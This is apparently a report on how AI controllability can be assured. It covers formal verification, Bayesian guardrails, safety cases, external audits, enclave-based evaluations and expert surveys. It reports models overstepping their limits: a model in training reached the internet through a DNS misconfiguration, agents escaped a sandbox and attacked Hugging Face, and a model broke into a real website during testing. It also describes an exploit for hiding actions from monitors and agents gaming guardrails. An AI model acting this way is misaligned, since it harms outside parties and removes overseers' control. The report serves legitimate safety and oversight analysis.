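AI is well suited to writing proofs because nobody has to trust the AI that wrote them. A small program checks each step, and Dalrymple and colleagues say it needs only a few hundred lines of human-written code. This avoids the problem of AI overseers that need overseers of their own. A model can exploit a flawed test, but to get an invalid proof accepted, it would have to find a fault in the checker.

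As of May 2026, it was still a hope that AI would reduce the effort of proof. Ammann writes that this effort has historically scaled poorly with the size of the system and that AI tools stand to change that, but she presents the change as one of the programme's bets. The figure she gives is for ordinary programming, where Claude Opus 4.6 rebuilt a 16,000-line bioinformatics toolkit that would have taken an engineer an estimated two to seventeen weeks. This is good evidence that AI reduces the work of writing code, which increases the amount of code that needs verifying, but it doesn't measure how much work a proof takes.

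Faster proofs would also leave the time spent writing and reviewing specifications unchanged. Suppose verifying the bank's control software takes ten weeks, seven for the proof and three for the specification. If AI makes the proof ten times faster, the total falls to 3.7 weeks, so the whole job is less than three times faster. For this reason, Ammann expects human scrutiny to concentrate on specifications and assumptions. The speedup might matter more after an update that doesn't change the specification, when only the proof needs redoing.

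### Objections and replies

#### Nobody can write the specification

The requirement "never cause harm" is too vague for anyone to prove that a system meets it, and reasonable people disagree about borderline cases. Engineers can substitute a measurable requirement, but a capable system may satisfy the substitute while defeating its purpose. For instance, an agent that must keep supplier complaints low could make complaints harder to submit.

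Dalrymple and colleagues reply that engineers can often specify the whole system even when they can't specify a component. For example, they can define a collision for a self-driving car without defining perfect object recognition. Engineers can also use a rule that is sufficient for safety but stricter than necessary, such as forbidding all payments to new accounts. Dalrymple and colleagues add that other approaches to AI safety need formal objectives too. This argument is weaker, because a tester can ask a person to judge an ambiguous case, whereas a verifier needs the definition beforehand.

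#### The world model will be wrong

Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a world model can include its own uncertainty. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each of n steps, a system that provably meets its specification inside the model will meet it in reality with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ.

If the bank's world model has a 1-in-100,000 chance of being wrong about each payment, and the agent makes 50,000 payments a year, the guarantee for the whole year is only about 61 percent. The bank also has to estimate ε from data or judgement, because no proof can supply it.

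Proponents of proof-based assurance also argue that an AI system can be dangerous only if it can plan reliably, which would mean that accurate world models are possible. But an agent needs only one plan that works, while the verifier's model has to cover every plan the agent might try. Their best reply is that every safety method makes assumptions about the world, and using a world model at least makes them explicit. For example, a bank that knows its proof assumes the payment system responds within three seconds can monitor response times and pause the agent when the system slows down.

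People are particularly hard to model, so Dalrymple and colleagues suggest considering a whole set of things a person might do, instead of predicting what they will do. The verifier would require the system to be safe for every action in the set. A larger set makes the result more trustworthy, but also makes it more likely that no useful system passes.

#### Frontier models are too large

Proving even simple properties of ordinary software takes highly specialised work. Dalrymple and colleagues propose dividing a system into components, proving something about each, and combining the results, using AI for most of the work. They concede that some AI components have no formal specification, so researchers would have to infer what each part must guarantee to the others. They also propose replacing neural networks with ordinary, verifiable code where possible. That could work for the bank's payment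 rules, but it is hard to imagine such code interpreting a supplier's angry email.

In January 2026 Dalrymple lowered his estimate of the probability that AI causes human extinction from 40–50 percent to 5–8 percent, even assuming no further progress on alignment, according to *No, alignment isn't solved*, an article in the AI news outlet Transformer. If he is right, society needs guaranteed safe AI less urgently, but this doesn't affect whether it is feasible.

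### A guardrail that estimates harm

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio et al., 2025) proposes a guardrail built on a "Scientist AI", a system that explains and predicts but has no goals of its own. When an agent proposes an action, the Scientist AI estimates the probability that the action will cause harm, and the guardrail blocks the action if the estimate is too high. This approach would not require proving anything about the agent.

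The method is Bayesian, which means that the system considers many theories of the world and gives each a probability based on the data. Say the agent wants to pay an invoice. The Scientist AI gives a 98 percent probability to the theory that the supplier is genuine, in which case paying has a 0.1 percent chance of causing harm. It gives 2 percent to the theory that the invoice is a fraud, in which case the chance of harm is 90 percent. The average is

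0.98 × 0.001 + 0.02 × 0.9 ≈ 0.019,

or about 1.9 percent. A guardrail with a 1 percent threshold would block the payment.

A more cautious guardrail would use the worst estimate from any theory that is still plausible, which here is 90 percent. It would exclude theories that the data have made too improbable, using a cut-off called α. If α is 1 percent, the guardrail keeps the fraud theory. At 5 percent, it excludes that theory, so the estimate falls to 0.1 percent and the payment goes through.

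### What the probability bound assumes

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024) provides mathematics for guardrails of this kind. The probability that the cautious estimate is at least as high as the true probability of harm is no less than

1 − α / P(true theory),

where P(true theory) is the probability that the system gave the true theory before seeing any data. If that was 1 in 1,000 and α is 1 in 10,000, the bound is 90 percent. If the system gave the true theory only 1 in 100,000, the formula produces −9, which guarantees nothing. Lowering α would restore the bound, but then more far-fetched theories stay in and the guardrail blocks more ordinary payments.

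The bound therefore assumes that the system considers the true theory and gives it a reasonable starting probability. Researchers can ensure this in a toy problem, but a bank deals with thousands of suppliers and with fraudsters who invent new tricks, so the theories considered are unlikely to include one that is both complete and true. An approximate theory might be good enough in practice, but the bound would then need a further argument about how good the approximation is.

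Another version of the mathematics assumes that observations are independent and come from the same source. This assumption usually fails for an agent, because its actions change what it sees next. Exact Bayesian reasoning over many theories also requires too much computation. Dalrymple and colleagues expect large neural networks to approximate it increasingly well with more training, but a bound for the exact calculation doesn't automatically hold for the approximation.

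In simulations, the number of deaths depended heavily on the threshold for rejecting actions. One test ran for 10,000 episodes, in which an agent could collect rewards or die. Even an idealized guardrail that was given the true theory allowed frequent deaths when it permitted actions with up to a 10 percent chance of harm. The threshold applies to each action separately, so the risk accumulates: twenty independent actions with a 10 percent chance of harm each give an 88 percent chance of at least one harm. With a low enough threshold, deaths fell almost to zero. The cautious guardrail's performance also depended strongly on α, though for larger values of α it overestimated harm much more often than the bound guaranteed.

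An agent could also try to get an action approved by describing circumstances that are almost impossible. A conditional probability has the probability of its condition in the denominator,

P(harm | scenario) = P(harm and scenario) / P(scenario),

so the estimate becomes undefined as P(scenario) approaches zero. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* includes a simple remedy, which is for the guardrail to reject any request whose premise is too improbable. It also allows one Scientist AI to check another when the stakes are high.

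### "Could guarantee" and "not possible"

The 2026 Singapore Consensus makes two claims about this research that are hard to reconcile. Casper and Mindermann say in the discussion of guardrails that certain approaches could guarantee that unsafe actions will be identified, "with quantitative error bounds". In the discussion of verification, they say that current methods cannot give strong assurance about frontier systems' behaviour.

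The two statements don't strictly contradict each other, because one is about a future guardrail and the other is about existing models and methods. A guardrail also blocks actions, so it could in principle make a system safe even if no one can predict what the agent inside it will propose.

But the statement about guardrails is stronger than the mathematics supports. The bound limits how often the guardrail underestimates harm. It holds only if the true theory had a reasonable starting probability and the computation is accurate enough. A standards committee that read "could guarantee" by itself might require a guardrail with a certified error rate, which nobody can yet supply for a frontier agent. The statement about verification is a safer guide for a standard written now.

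### How a safety case works

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The argument doesn't need a proof at every step. Safety-critical industries have long used such arguments. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) extends the idea to development, so that AI companies would have to explain why a system is safe enough to train as well as to release.

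A safety case supports its main claim with smaller claims, evidence for each of them, and an argument that connects them. The evidence can be a proof, a test, an incident record or the outcome of a debate between two AI systems. For the bank's agent, the main claim might be that the agent is safe enough to pay approved suppliers, supported by the four claims below.

| Claim | Evidence | What could make it false |
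|---|---|---|
| The stop mechanism works within five seconds | Proof about the control software, timing tests | A slow payment system |
| The agent can't get around the mechanism | Attempts by testers to make it do so | A route that nobody tried |
| An operator notices trouble and gives the command | Unannounced drills | An alarm at three in the morning |
| The agent can do little damage before it halts | A cap on payments per minute | Someone raised the cap last month |

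The main claim depends on all four, so it can't be more probable than the weakest of them. Suppose the bank is 99 percent sure of the stop mechanism, 95 percent sure that the agent can't get around it, 60 percent sure of the operator and 95 percent sure of the damage limit. If these are independent, the probability that all four hold is about 53.6 percent. A better proof that raises the 99 percent to 99.999 percent would raise the combined probability to only 54.1 percent. The bank would do better to spend the money on training the operators, or on a monitor that gives the stop command automatically.

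A second safeguard can strengthen a safety case considerably, but only if the two don't fail together. The same is true of a second AI overseer. If both safeguards run on the same cloud account, one stolen password could disable them. The assumption that the safeguards are independent is then the weakest part of the case, and it is easy to overlook because it isn't part of either safeguard.

### OpenAI's proposal for training runs

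OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from 28 September 2026, proposes requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. It calls full safety cases "an aspirational north star". OpenAI accepts that they will be hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because new and complex behaviour emerges at each level of capability. A claim that held for one model may therefore fail for the next.

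The guidelines include some specific safeguards. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, developers should:

- check training tasks for flaws that reward cheating;
- set thresholds at which a model's recognition of tests blocks further progress;
- use partly trained models to attack their own sandboxes;
- store agents' transcripts where nobody can alter them;
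- pause a run automatically when a monitor raises a serious alert.

These safeguards would supply evidence for a safety case but not the argument, because a developer could adopt all of them without stating what level of risk it considers acceptable or why the safeguards together achieve it. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi says full adoption would be a great improvement on current practice, but doubts that it would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI. He also wants developers to count a model's attempts at misbehaviour as incidents even when a safeguard stops them. He is right, because counting only successful attempts would make the model look better behaved than it is.

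The September guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, so they wouldn't apply to the bank's agent once it was in use. By November OpenAI had gone beyond those guidelines. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says the company has introduced safety cases and requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and again before external release.

### OpenAI's November argument as a safety case

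The November post is an overview rather than a complete safety case, but its argument about training has the same parts. Its main claim is that OpenAI can responsibly train frontier models if they have no live internet access. Its supporting argument is that several layers protect the outside world, so if one fails, another limits the damage or raises an alarm. As evidence, OpenAI reports that teams of its strongest models continuously try to escape and to contact agents they should be isolated from.

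An incident on 20 September had already tested this reasoning. A model in training exploited a misconfiguration in DNS, the system that translates web addresses, and reached the internet. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, a monitor flagged the breach within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. A safety case that relied on isolation alone would have failed. The incident supports the argument for several layers, but it doesn't show how often isolation and monitoring would fail together.

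OpenAI also replayed the July attack on Hugging Face through its expanded monitoring system. The system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. This is weaker evidence because OpenAI expanded the system after the attack, when its designers already knew about the incident.

The post also describes a stop mechanism that resembles the bank's. OpenAI's "Control Room" can stop further output from a research model within 35 seconds of a command, as the Chinese technology site IT之家 reports in *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. OpenAI built it into the infrastructure that runs the models, so research projects don't each have to provide their own switch. The design is sound, and it comes with a specific performance figure, which most laws and standards on stopping AI lack. But 35 seconds is seven times the bank's limit, and the mechanism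 stops only the model's output, not jobs already running elsewhere.

The switch is also the fastest part of the process. In August OpenAI aimed to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern surfacing, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). Staff then had up to 30 more minutes to decide whether it was a false alarm before they were expected to pause the activity. Under those targets, an agent could run for about an hour after the first sign of trouble, and the 35 seconds would be about 1 percent of that. In the September incident, 18 minutes passed before anyone began to review the alert. An agent issuing 20 commands a second could have issued more than 21,000 by then. OpenAI could therefore strengthen its case more by detecting problems sooner, or by pausing runs automatically, than by making the switch faster.

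## Can an outsider check what a developer claims?

The 35-second stop is OpenAI's own figure. A bank or regulator that wanted to rely on it would need someone else to time the switch and find out which models it covers. Any result that only the developer can produce has this weakness, even if the test is valid, because the developer also chooses which versions to test and which results to publish.

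Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, cite a case in which a leading AI company tested 27 private versions of a model on Chatbot Arena and then published the top scorer. The same practice would ruin the bank's halt test. Suppose a developer has 27 versions of the payments agent, and each ignores one stop command in a hundred. Any one version has about a 4.9 percent chance of getting through 300 trials without a failure. If the versions fail independently, the chance that at least one of them does so is

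1 − (1 − 0.049)²⁷ ≈ 0.74.

The developer could publish that clean record without lying, but an outsider who had seen all 27 records would know it was weak evidence.

### What each kind of access can support

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that most outside assessments rely on public information and products that anyone can use. For example, an evaluator who can only send queries to a bank's AI agent can tell it to stop and count how often it obeys. Her result applies only to the version she reached and the kinds of task she tried. She can't tell whether the bank uses the same version, or whether a filter blocked some of her requests before the model saw them. Some developers let evaluators switch such filters off and compare several versions.

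An outsider with access to the weights and internal activity can study what the agent might do if its safeguards failed. She can remove its trained refusals, attack it internally or train a probe on its activations. Training records show whether any reward depended on the chain of thought, and may reveal that her test had leaked into the training data.

An outsider can use company records and interviews to check whether anyone would use the stop mechanism. She can read the log of past alerts and ask the night shift who may give the stop command and when they last practised it.

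Access to the model does not let outsiders check a stop mechanism outside it. For that, they need the source code and permissions of the control software. Two researchers, one from METR and one from Redwood Research, got this kind of access in a pilot at OpenAI. From 21 July to 11 August 2026, they could see internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. They found an exploit that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring, and a possible way for OpenAI's Codex agents to get round their restrictions and act with all of a user's permissions.

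Both flaws were in the software around the model, so an evaluator who could only query the model would have had little chance of finding them. OpenAI says it has fixed everything that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood haven't verified the fixes.

*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) proposes standard levels of access, so that companies and evaluators can at least describe what they have agreed. The levels are based on public information, which may not match what companies allow in private. Similarly, OpenAI's *trustworthy third party evaluations foundations* recommends that evaluation reports specify which claim the test setup was designed to support. A report on the bank's agent would then have to state whether the evaluator had tested the model, the control software or both.

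### How much confidence an audit can give

Brundage and colleagues define frontier AI auditing as rigorous third-party checking of developers' safety and security claims, with deep and secure access to non-public information. They propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) and stress that their cost estimates are very uncertain.

| Level | Typical length | Estimated cost | Readiness, as estimated in January 2026 |
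|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | $300,000–600,000 | Achievable now |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

At AAL-1, an auditor could send stop commands to several versions of the bank's agent, but she would take the developer's word for most other things. At AAL-2, she would repeat a sample of the developer's own halt tests, verify most of its safety case, and compare statistical patterns in the models' output to confirm that the bank's agent is the one she tested. She would still assume that the parts she hadn't sampled were similar and that nobody was deceiving her.

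At AAL-3, an auditor paid by someone other than the developer could examine any system or decision over several years. AAL-4 adds measures meant to catch a company or country determined to cheat. The levels describe how confident the auditor is in the findings, so an AAL-4 audit could also show with little doubt that a company's safeguards are poor.

Brundage and colleagues warn that audit conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks. They want each finding to come with a list of the assumptions it depends on, and to lapse automatically when one of them fails. A finding that the bank's agent halts in time might lapse on the day the bank connects the agent to a new payment system. This is a practical way to deal with outdated evidence, though someone still has to choose the right assumptions.

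Several contributors work for METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and other organisations that assess AI companies, so they have a stake in the market they propose. They also know from experience what developers withhold from evaluators.

### Testing a secret model with secret tests

Developers don't want to hand over weights that are very expensive to produce and that a thief could misuse. Evaluators don't want developers to see their tests, because developers may then train models on them, even by accident. Trask and colleagues cite research that found strong evidence of such leaks for about half of 31 models. Yet an evaluator who tests a model through the developer's ordinary service sends every prompt to the developer in plain text. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) criticises many earlier proposals for protecting only the developer's secrets.

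Trask and colleagues protect both sides with a secure enclave, a protected environment on a chip that encrypts everything it holds in memory, so that even the owner of the server can't read it. A double-blind evaluation of the bank's agent would go like this:

1. The developer and the evaluator agree what to test, and one of them rents a server with an enclave. Whoever rents it can switch it off but has no other special powers.
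2. Each asks the enclave for a signed fingerprint of its software and checks that it is running the program they agreed on.
3. If their code has to fit together, each uploads a mock version of the model or the test for the other to practise with.
4. The developer uploads the model and the code that runs it. The evaluator uploads her prompts and scoring code. Each may black out the secret parts of their code.
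5. Software in the enclave checks that the blacked-out parts use only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out. Each side reads the rest of the other's code and approves it.
6. The enclave runs the test and gives the result to whichever side they chose beforehand. It then shuts down and destroys its temporary encryption keys.

Step 5 relies on the fact that a company's secret recipe consists mostly of elementary operations that aren't secret, such as adding two lists of numbers. The evaluator doesn't need to see the recipe if she knows that every operation in it is harmless.

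### What the pilots achieved

The UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and OpenMined, which develops the privacy software, tried an early version in 2024. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) describes a rehearsal that used no confidential material. Anthropic supplied GPT-2, an old public model, and the institute supplied public biology questions. Once everything was in place, the evaluation took less than two hours, though according to Trask and colleagues it used only five rows of the dataset.

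In November 2026, Trask and colleagues published a pilot that was, as far as they know, the first to protect both one organisation's proprietary model and another's secret benchmark. Google supplied Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The prompts came from AILuminate, a safety benchmark run by the industry consortium MLCommons, and covered subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. No model had processed them before. Staff at AVERI, a research institute for AI auditing, decrypted and judged the answers. Singapore's AI safety institute tested the same model with its own secret prompts.

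Trask and colleagues publish no scores, so the pilot is evidence about the procedure but not about how safe the model is. The engineers couldn't inspect all of Gemini's code or check it all against the approved list, because it used proprietary functions that they found too hard to replace. AVERI knew about this gap and accepted it.

Google also ran the cloud service and verified the enclave's signature. An enclave protects its users as long as the cloud provider and the chip's manufacturer don't collude, but Google was also the company that was not supposed to see the prompts. The pilot therefore gave AVERI much weaker protection than the "cryptographic guarantees" that Trask and colleagues claim for the method.

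### What engineers still have to build

The pilot supports Casper and Mindermann's view that secure evaluation is feasible. Much of the remaining work is routine but large. The pilot used a single Nvidia chip with 80 gigabytes of memory. Storing a model with a trillion parameters at one byte each would take 13 such chips, and running it would take more memory, so engineers have to connect many enclaves securely. They also have to run frontier models on code that outsiders can inspect, and let someone other than the model's owner verify the signature. Trask and colleagues find that, for now, legal agreements and code review slow an evaluation more than the computing does.

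Agents add a further difficulty because the bank's agent needs outgoing connections to do its work, and the enclave blocks them to protect secrets. An evaluator would have to put a simulated payment system, simulated suppliers and any sub-agents inside the enclave, and the agent might then recognise the simulation.

Outside testers also have to contain the models they test. OpenAI describes an evaluation by the security company Irregular in which models were supposed to have no internet access, but a configuration error gave them access. The name of a fictional target happened to match a real domain, and a model broke into the real website.

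An evaluator may need only queries and good logs to measure how long an agent takes to halt, but probably needs access to the agent's internals to investigate whether it would disable its stop mechanism. Each extra function that the evaluator may run inside the enclave is another way the model's secrets could leak, so the developer and the evaluator have to decide how much risk the answer justifies.

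### What a chip signs

The signed fingerprint in step 2 is an example of hardware attestation. The manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip, and the chip derives a private signing key from them. The manufacturer also publishes a certificate that lets anyone check whether a signature came from a genuine chip.

As the enclave starts, it computes a hash for each layer of software. A hash is a short number that changes if anyone alters the software. The chip signs a report that lists the hashes and includes a random number supplied by the evaluator, so that nobody can send her an old report. She checks the signature, then compares the hashes with those of the software she expects. If the software is open source, she can build it herself and check that she gets the same hashes. She still has to trust the manufacturer for the lowest layers, which are closed source.

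Attestation could help the tester who saw the bank's agent halt on Monday find out which version the bank was using on Tuesday. If the developer's servers signed hashes of the model and its control software, she could compare them with the hashes of the versions she had tested. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes hardware that could also prove that a developer had run certain tests at regular intervals during training.

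But the signature identifies the software and doesn't describe its behaviour. The chip will sign the hash of an agent that ignores one stop command in fifty, just as it will sign the hash of one that always obeys. The record is useful only with a valid test of the same version.

Deciding what to include in the hash is also hard. If the hash leaves out the agent's memory and permissions, the bank can change both without anyone noticing. If it includes them, it changes whenever the agent learns something, such as a supplier's new address, and no longer matches anything the tester has examined.

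Trask and colleagues speculate that attestation could one day stop a model that tampered with its own environment, because the hash would no longer match. In their design, however, the enclave measures each layer as it loads. A model that changed a program already running might not alter those measurements, so the enclave would have to keep measuring after loading to detect the change.

### Checking compliance across borders

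Governments that agreed to limit AI development would need to know that the other side was complying. Brundage and colleagues designed AAL-4 partly for this purpose, and mention an agreement between the United States and China on baseline safety standards as a possible use. Several independent teams would check signed records from the chips, take some chips apart to look for tampering, inspect data centres at short notice and interview staff.

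If someone has tampered with 1 percent of a country's chips, inspectors who dismantle 300 chosen at random have about a 95 percent chance of including at least one tampered chip, by the same arithmetic as for the halt test. They would still have to recognise the tampering, and they can only sample chips they know about. Attestation can't reveal what happens on chips in an undeclared data centre.

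Trust in the manufacturer is also harder to justify between rival states. The enclave in Google's pilot relied on chips from Intel and Nvidia, both American companies. A Chinese inspector who accepted their signatures would have to believe that neither company was helping the US government cheat.

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered AAL-4 infeasible but estimated that it could become feasible by late 2027 if significant investment began soon. That date now looks optimistic, because ten months after that estimate, the published double-blind pilot still ran on one chip and relied on the model's owner to verify the signature. Much of AAL-4 is better suited to checking limits on computing power than to checking controllability, because a government could keep every promise about its chips and still run agents that it couldn't stop.

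### Systems that never leave the company

The agents that attacked Hugging Face were part of a test inside OpenAI, so no customer could have examined them beforehand. Developers have many such systems, including research models, previews for partners and internal tools with wider permissions than the public product. Brundage and colleagues warn of "portfolio blindness", in which an auditor correctly finds that the flagship product is well controlled but misses a riskier system elsewhere in the company.

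An outsider may not even know that an internal system exists. One way to find out is compute accounting, which compares the computing power a company has with the amount its declared projects used. If a company has 100 units and can account for only 90, the auditor asks about the other 10. Compute accounting is technically difficult, and auditors at the lower assurance levels will probably have to trust the company's figures.

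Developers sometimes let outsiders test models before release. OpenAI's *strengthening safety with external testing* mentions secure access to early versions of GPT-5. But a model the company never intends to sell has no release date to prompt such a test.

Even evaluators with inside access may be unable to read everything. After the Hugging Face attack, two METR staff members and a researcher from another organisation spent a total of six days at OpenAI, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). To read the agents' 70,000 messages in that time, each of them would have had to read about eight a minute for eight hours a day. They instead delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, so the investigation itself relied on unverified AI overseers. One of the researchers, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the results were often wrong, overconfident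 or missing key details.

### Laws and pledges

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act gives outsiders some written claims to check. OpenAI's framework under the Act, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, documents how the company assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, and also covers loss of control. Brundage and colleagues judge that California's Act and New York's RAISE Act only partly cover unintended behaviour by AI systems, which includes an agent ignoring a stop command, while the EU's Code of Practice covers it fully. Outsiders need access to check whether a developer follows the procedures it publishes.

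In November 2026 California also sued OpenAI. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the state's attorney general called the Hugging Face attack one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". This report uses that term much more narrowly. A court can order a company to produce records that a voluntary evaluator can only request.

On 12 September Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to match Anthropic's pledge to embed outside evaluators and give them access similar to an employee's. Later that month, executives of six companies signed a White House accord. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that they agreed to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". The accord is voluntary, and a company could satisfy that wording while giving evaluators far less access than Altman had promised.

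Anthropic chose the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, with Accenture's AI business Faculty leading the work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay for this work directly and already runs a joint business group with Accenture. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. Anthropic is also discussing pilots with non-profit organisations that would fund their own work.

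In October OpenAI dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believed instead that they had lost their jobs because of how they communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes this. Outsiders can't easily tell who is right, but other employees may now be more careful about what they tell an evaluator.

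### OpenAI's four embedded assessors

On 16 November OpenAI announced its *first phase of embedded assessments*, with four organisations.

| Assessor | Subject | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine their alignment or controls, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Narrower than METR had proposed |
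| Transluce | Quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks, starting in early December |
| Goodfire | Models' internal activity during training | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Outside evaluators will examine some AI systems that customers never see. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) lists internal use among the areas it will examine, and Transluce will have access to at least one internal-only model. However, Transluce may not publish results about such models, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Its complete findings will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

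Transluce also writes that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, who objects that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, OpenAI must be involved before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replies that assessors can ask to speak to more people, that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, and that it expects to deepen these relationships.

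Standards are lacking, but that doesn't explain why Altman promised employee-like access two months earlier. OpenAI has at least improved its terms for publication since the summer pilot. In that pilot, METR and Redwood could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted from their public summary. Transluce, which is taking no payment, will report which requests for access OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. Apollo can publish something it learned from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, but if OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo may say so.

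It helps readers when an outside evaluator discloses what a developer refused to share. If Transluce reported that OpenAI had withheld the logs of its alignment tests, for example, readers would know that Transluce had found no problems without making a full inspection.

Apollo's project is long enough to count as AAL-2, but that level also covers company practices more broadly. thezvi observes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. OpenAI and METR have provisionally agreed on a further study of the company's monitoring but have not yet agreed on the study's scope. None of the four announced projects measures how long OpenAI takes to stop a running model.

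## Why do researchers disagree about what can be solved soon?

Anyone with enough access could measure how long OpenAI takes to stop a running model, and few researchers would call that an unsolved scientific problem. They disagree much more about whether it will soon be possible to test if an agent would disable its own stop mechanism. This is partly because they disagree about facts, such as how quickly new models will make current methods inadequate, and partly because they disagree about how much risk to accept while those facts are unknown.

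### A survey of 53 experts

O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) tried to quantify these opinions in *Expert Survey*. The team, led from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, divided technical research on AI reliability and security into 105 areas and invited 515 researchers to rate the ones they knew well. Only 53 rated any between December 2024 and March 2025. About half of those were academics, and only one worked mainly for a government.

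Respondents rated their agreement with two statements about each area, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The importance statement was that solving the area's main problems, and using the solutions, would significantly reduce the risk of AI killing more than 100 people or doing more than $10 billion of damage. The tractability statement was that an extra $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress. O'Brien and colleagues multiplied the two average ratings to get a "promise" score out of 25. They dropped 29 areas that had too few ratings and ranked the other 76. The table shows those most relevant to controllability.

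| Area | Importance | Tractability | Promise | Rank | Raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluating deception, scheming, situational awareness and persuasion | 4.75 | 4.25 | 20.19 | 3 | 4 |
| Oversight and monitoring of language-model agents | 4.67 | 4.22 | 19.70 | 4 | 9 |
| Multi-agent security | 4.57 | 4.00 | 18.29 | 8 | 6–7 |
| Evaluation methodology and metrics | 4.14 | 4.20 | 17.40 | 14 | 14–15 |
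| Control mechanisms for untrusted models | 4.00 | 4.25 | 17.00 | 15 | 4 |
| Debate | 4.10 | 3.50 | 14.35 | 32 | 10 |
| Access control and interface hardening | 4.75 | 2.75 | 13.06 | 44 | 4 |
| Verifiable and robust AI architectures | 3.92 | 3.33 | 13.06 | 45 | 12 |
| Formal verification of AI systems | 3.82 | 3.09 | 11.80 | 54 | 11 |
| Control theory applications in AI safety | 3.09 | 2.60 | 8.04 | 72 | 10–11 |

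Monitoring and evaluation did well. Formal verification did badly, as did control theory, the mathematics behind autopilots and thermostats. None of the 105 areas has stopping or interrupting an agent in its name.

A high tractability score doesn't mean that a problem is close to a solution. The experts thought $10 million would buy measurable progress in evaluation methodology, and they may have been right, but more than a year later the 2026 Singapore Consensus still called evaluation an immature field. A standards committee needs a test that works, which is much harder to achieve than measurable progress.

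A low score can also mean that the budget is too small. O'Brien and colleagues think access control and similar security engineering probably need larger, multi-year programmes. Formal verification may have scored low for the same reason, since ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme alone had £59 million.

### How far apart the experts were

The survey's widest disagreement was over the tractability of verifiable architectures. The published mean and variance fit only one set of twelve ratings, which is five 5s, a 4, two 3s, a 2 and three 1s. Five experts therefore strongly agreed that $10 million would make a real difference, while three strongly disagreed. Only three of the twelve ratings are within a point of the 3.33 average. Experts agreed more about the tractability of monitoring agents, where the mean and variance fit only one set of nine ratings, which is three 5s, five 4s and a 3.

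An illustrative example shows how easily such a disagreement can reverse a ranking. Suppose a funder has to choose between two projects:

| Project | Importance | Tractability | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing halts across sub-agents | 4 | 4 | 16 |
| Detecting hidden tampering with a stop mechanism | 5 | 3 | 15 |

The timing project wins narrowly. If the tractability rating for detecting tampering rose from 3 to 4, the product of its ratings would be 20 and it would win easily instead. With four raters, one person changing a 1 to a 5 would raise the average by a full point.

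Real rankings can move almost as much. If the twelve raters of verifiable architectures were a random sample of experts, a 95 percent interval for their average tractability rating would run from about 2.2 to 4.4. With importance unchanged, the area could rank anywhere from 15th to 68th. The raters weren't a random sample, so the true uncertainty is probably larger. O'Brien and colleagues advise readers to treat the results as directional.

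*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a newer ranking based on somewhat different questions, collected the views of more than 20 leaders and experts through interviews and a workshop. It ranked areas separately by importance and cost-effectiveness. Permission frameworks for agents came third for importance and formal verification of security properties came ninth. A framework for managing the risks of agents came tenth for importance but fourth for cost-effectiveness.

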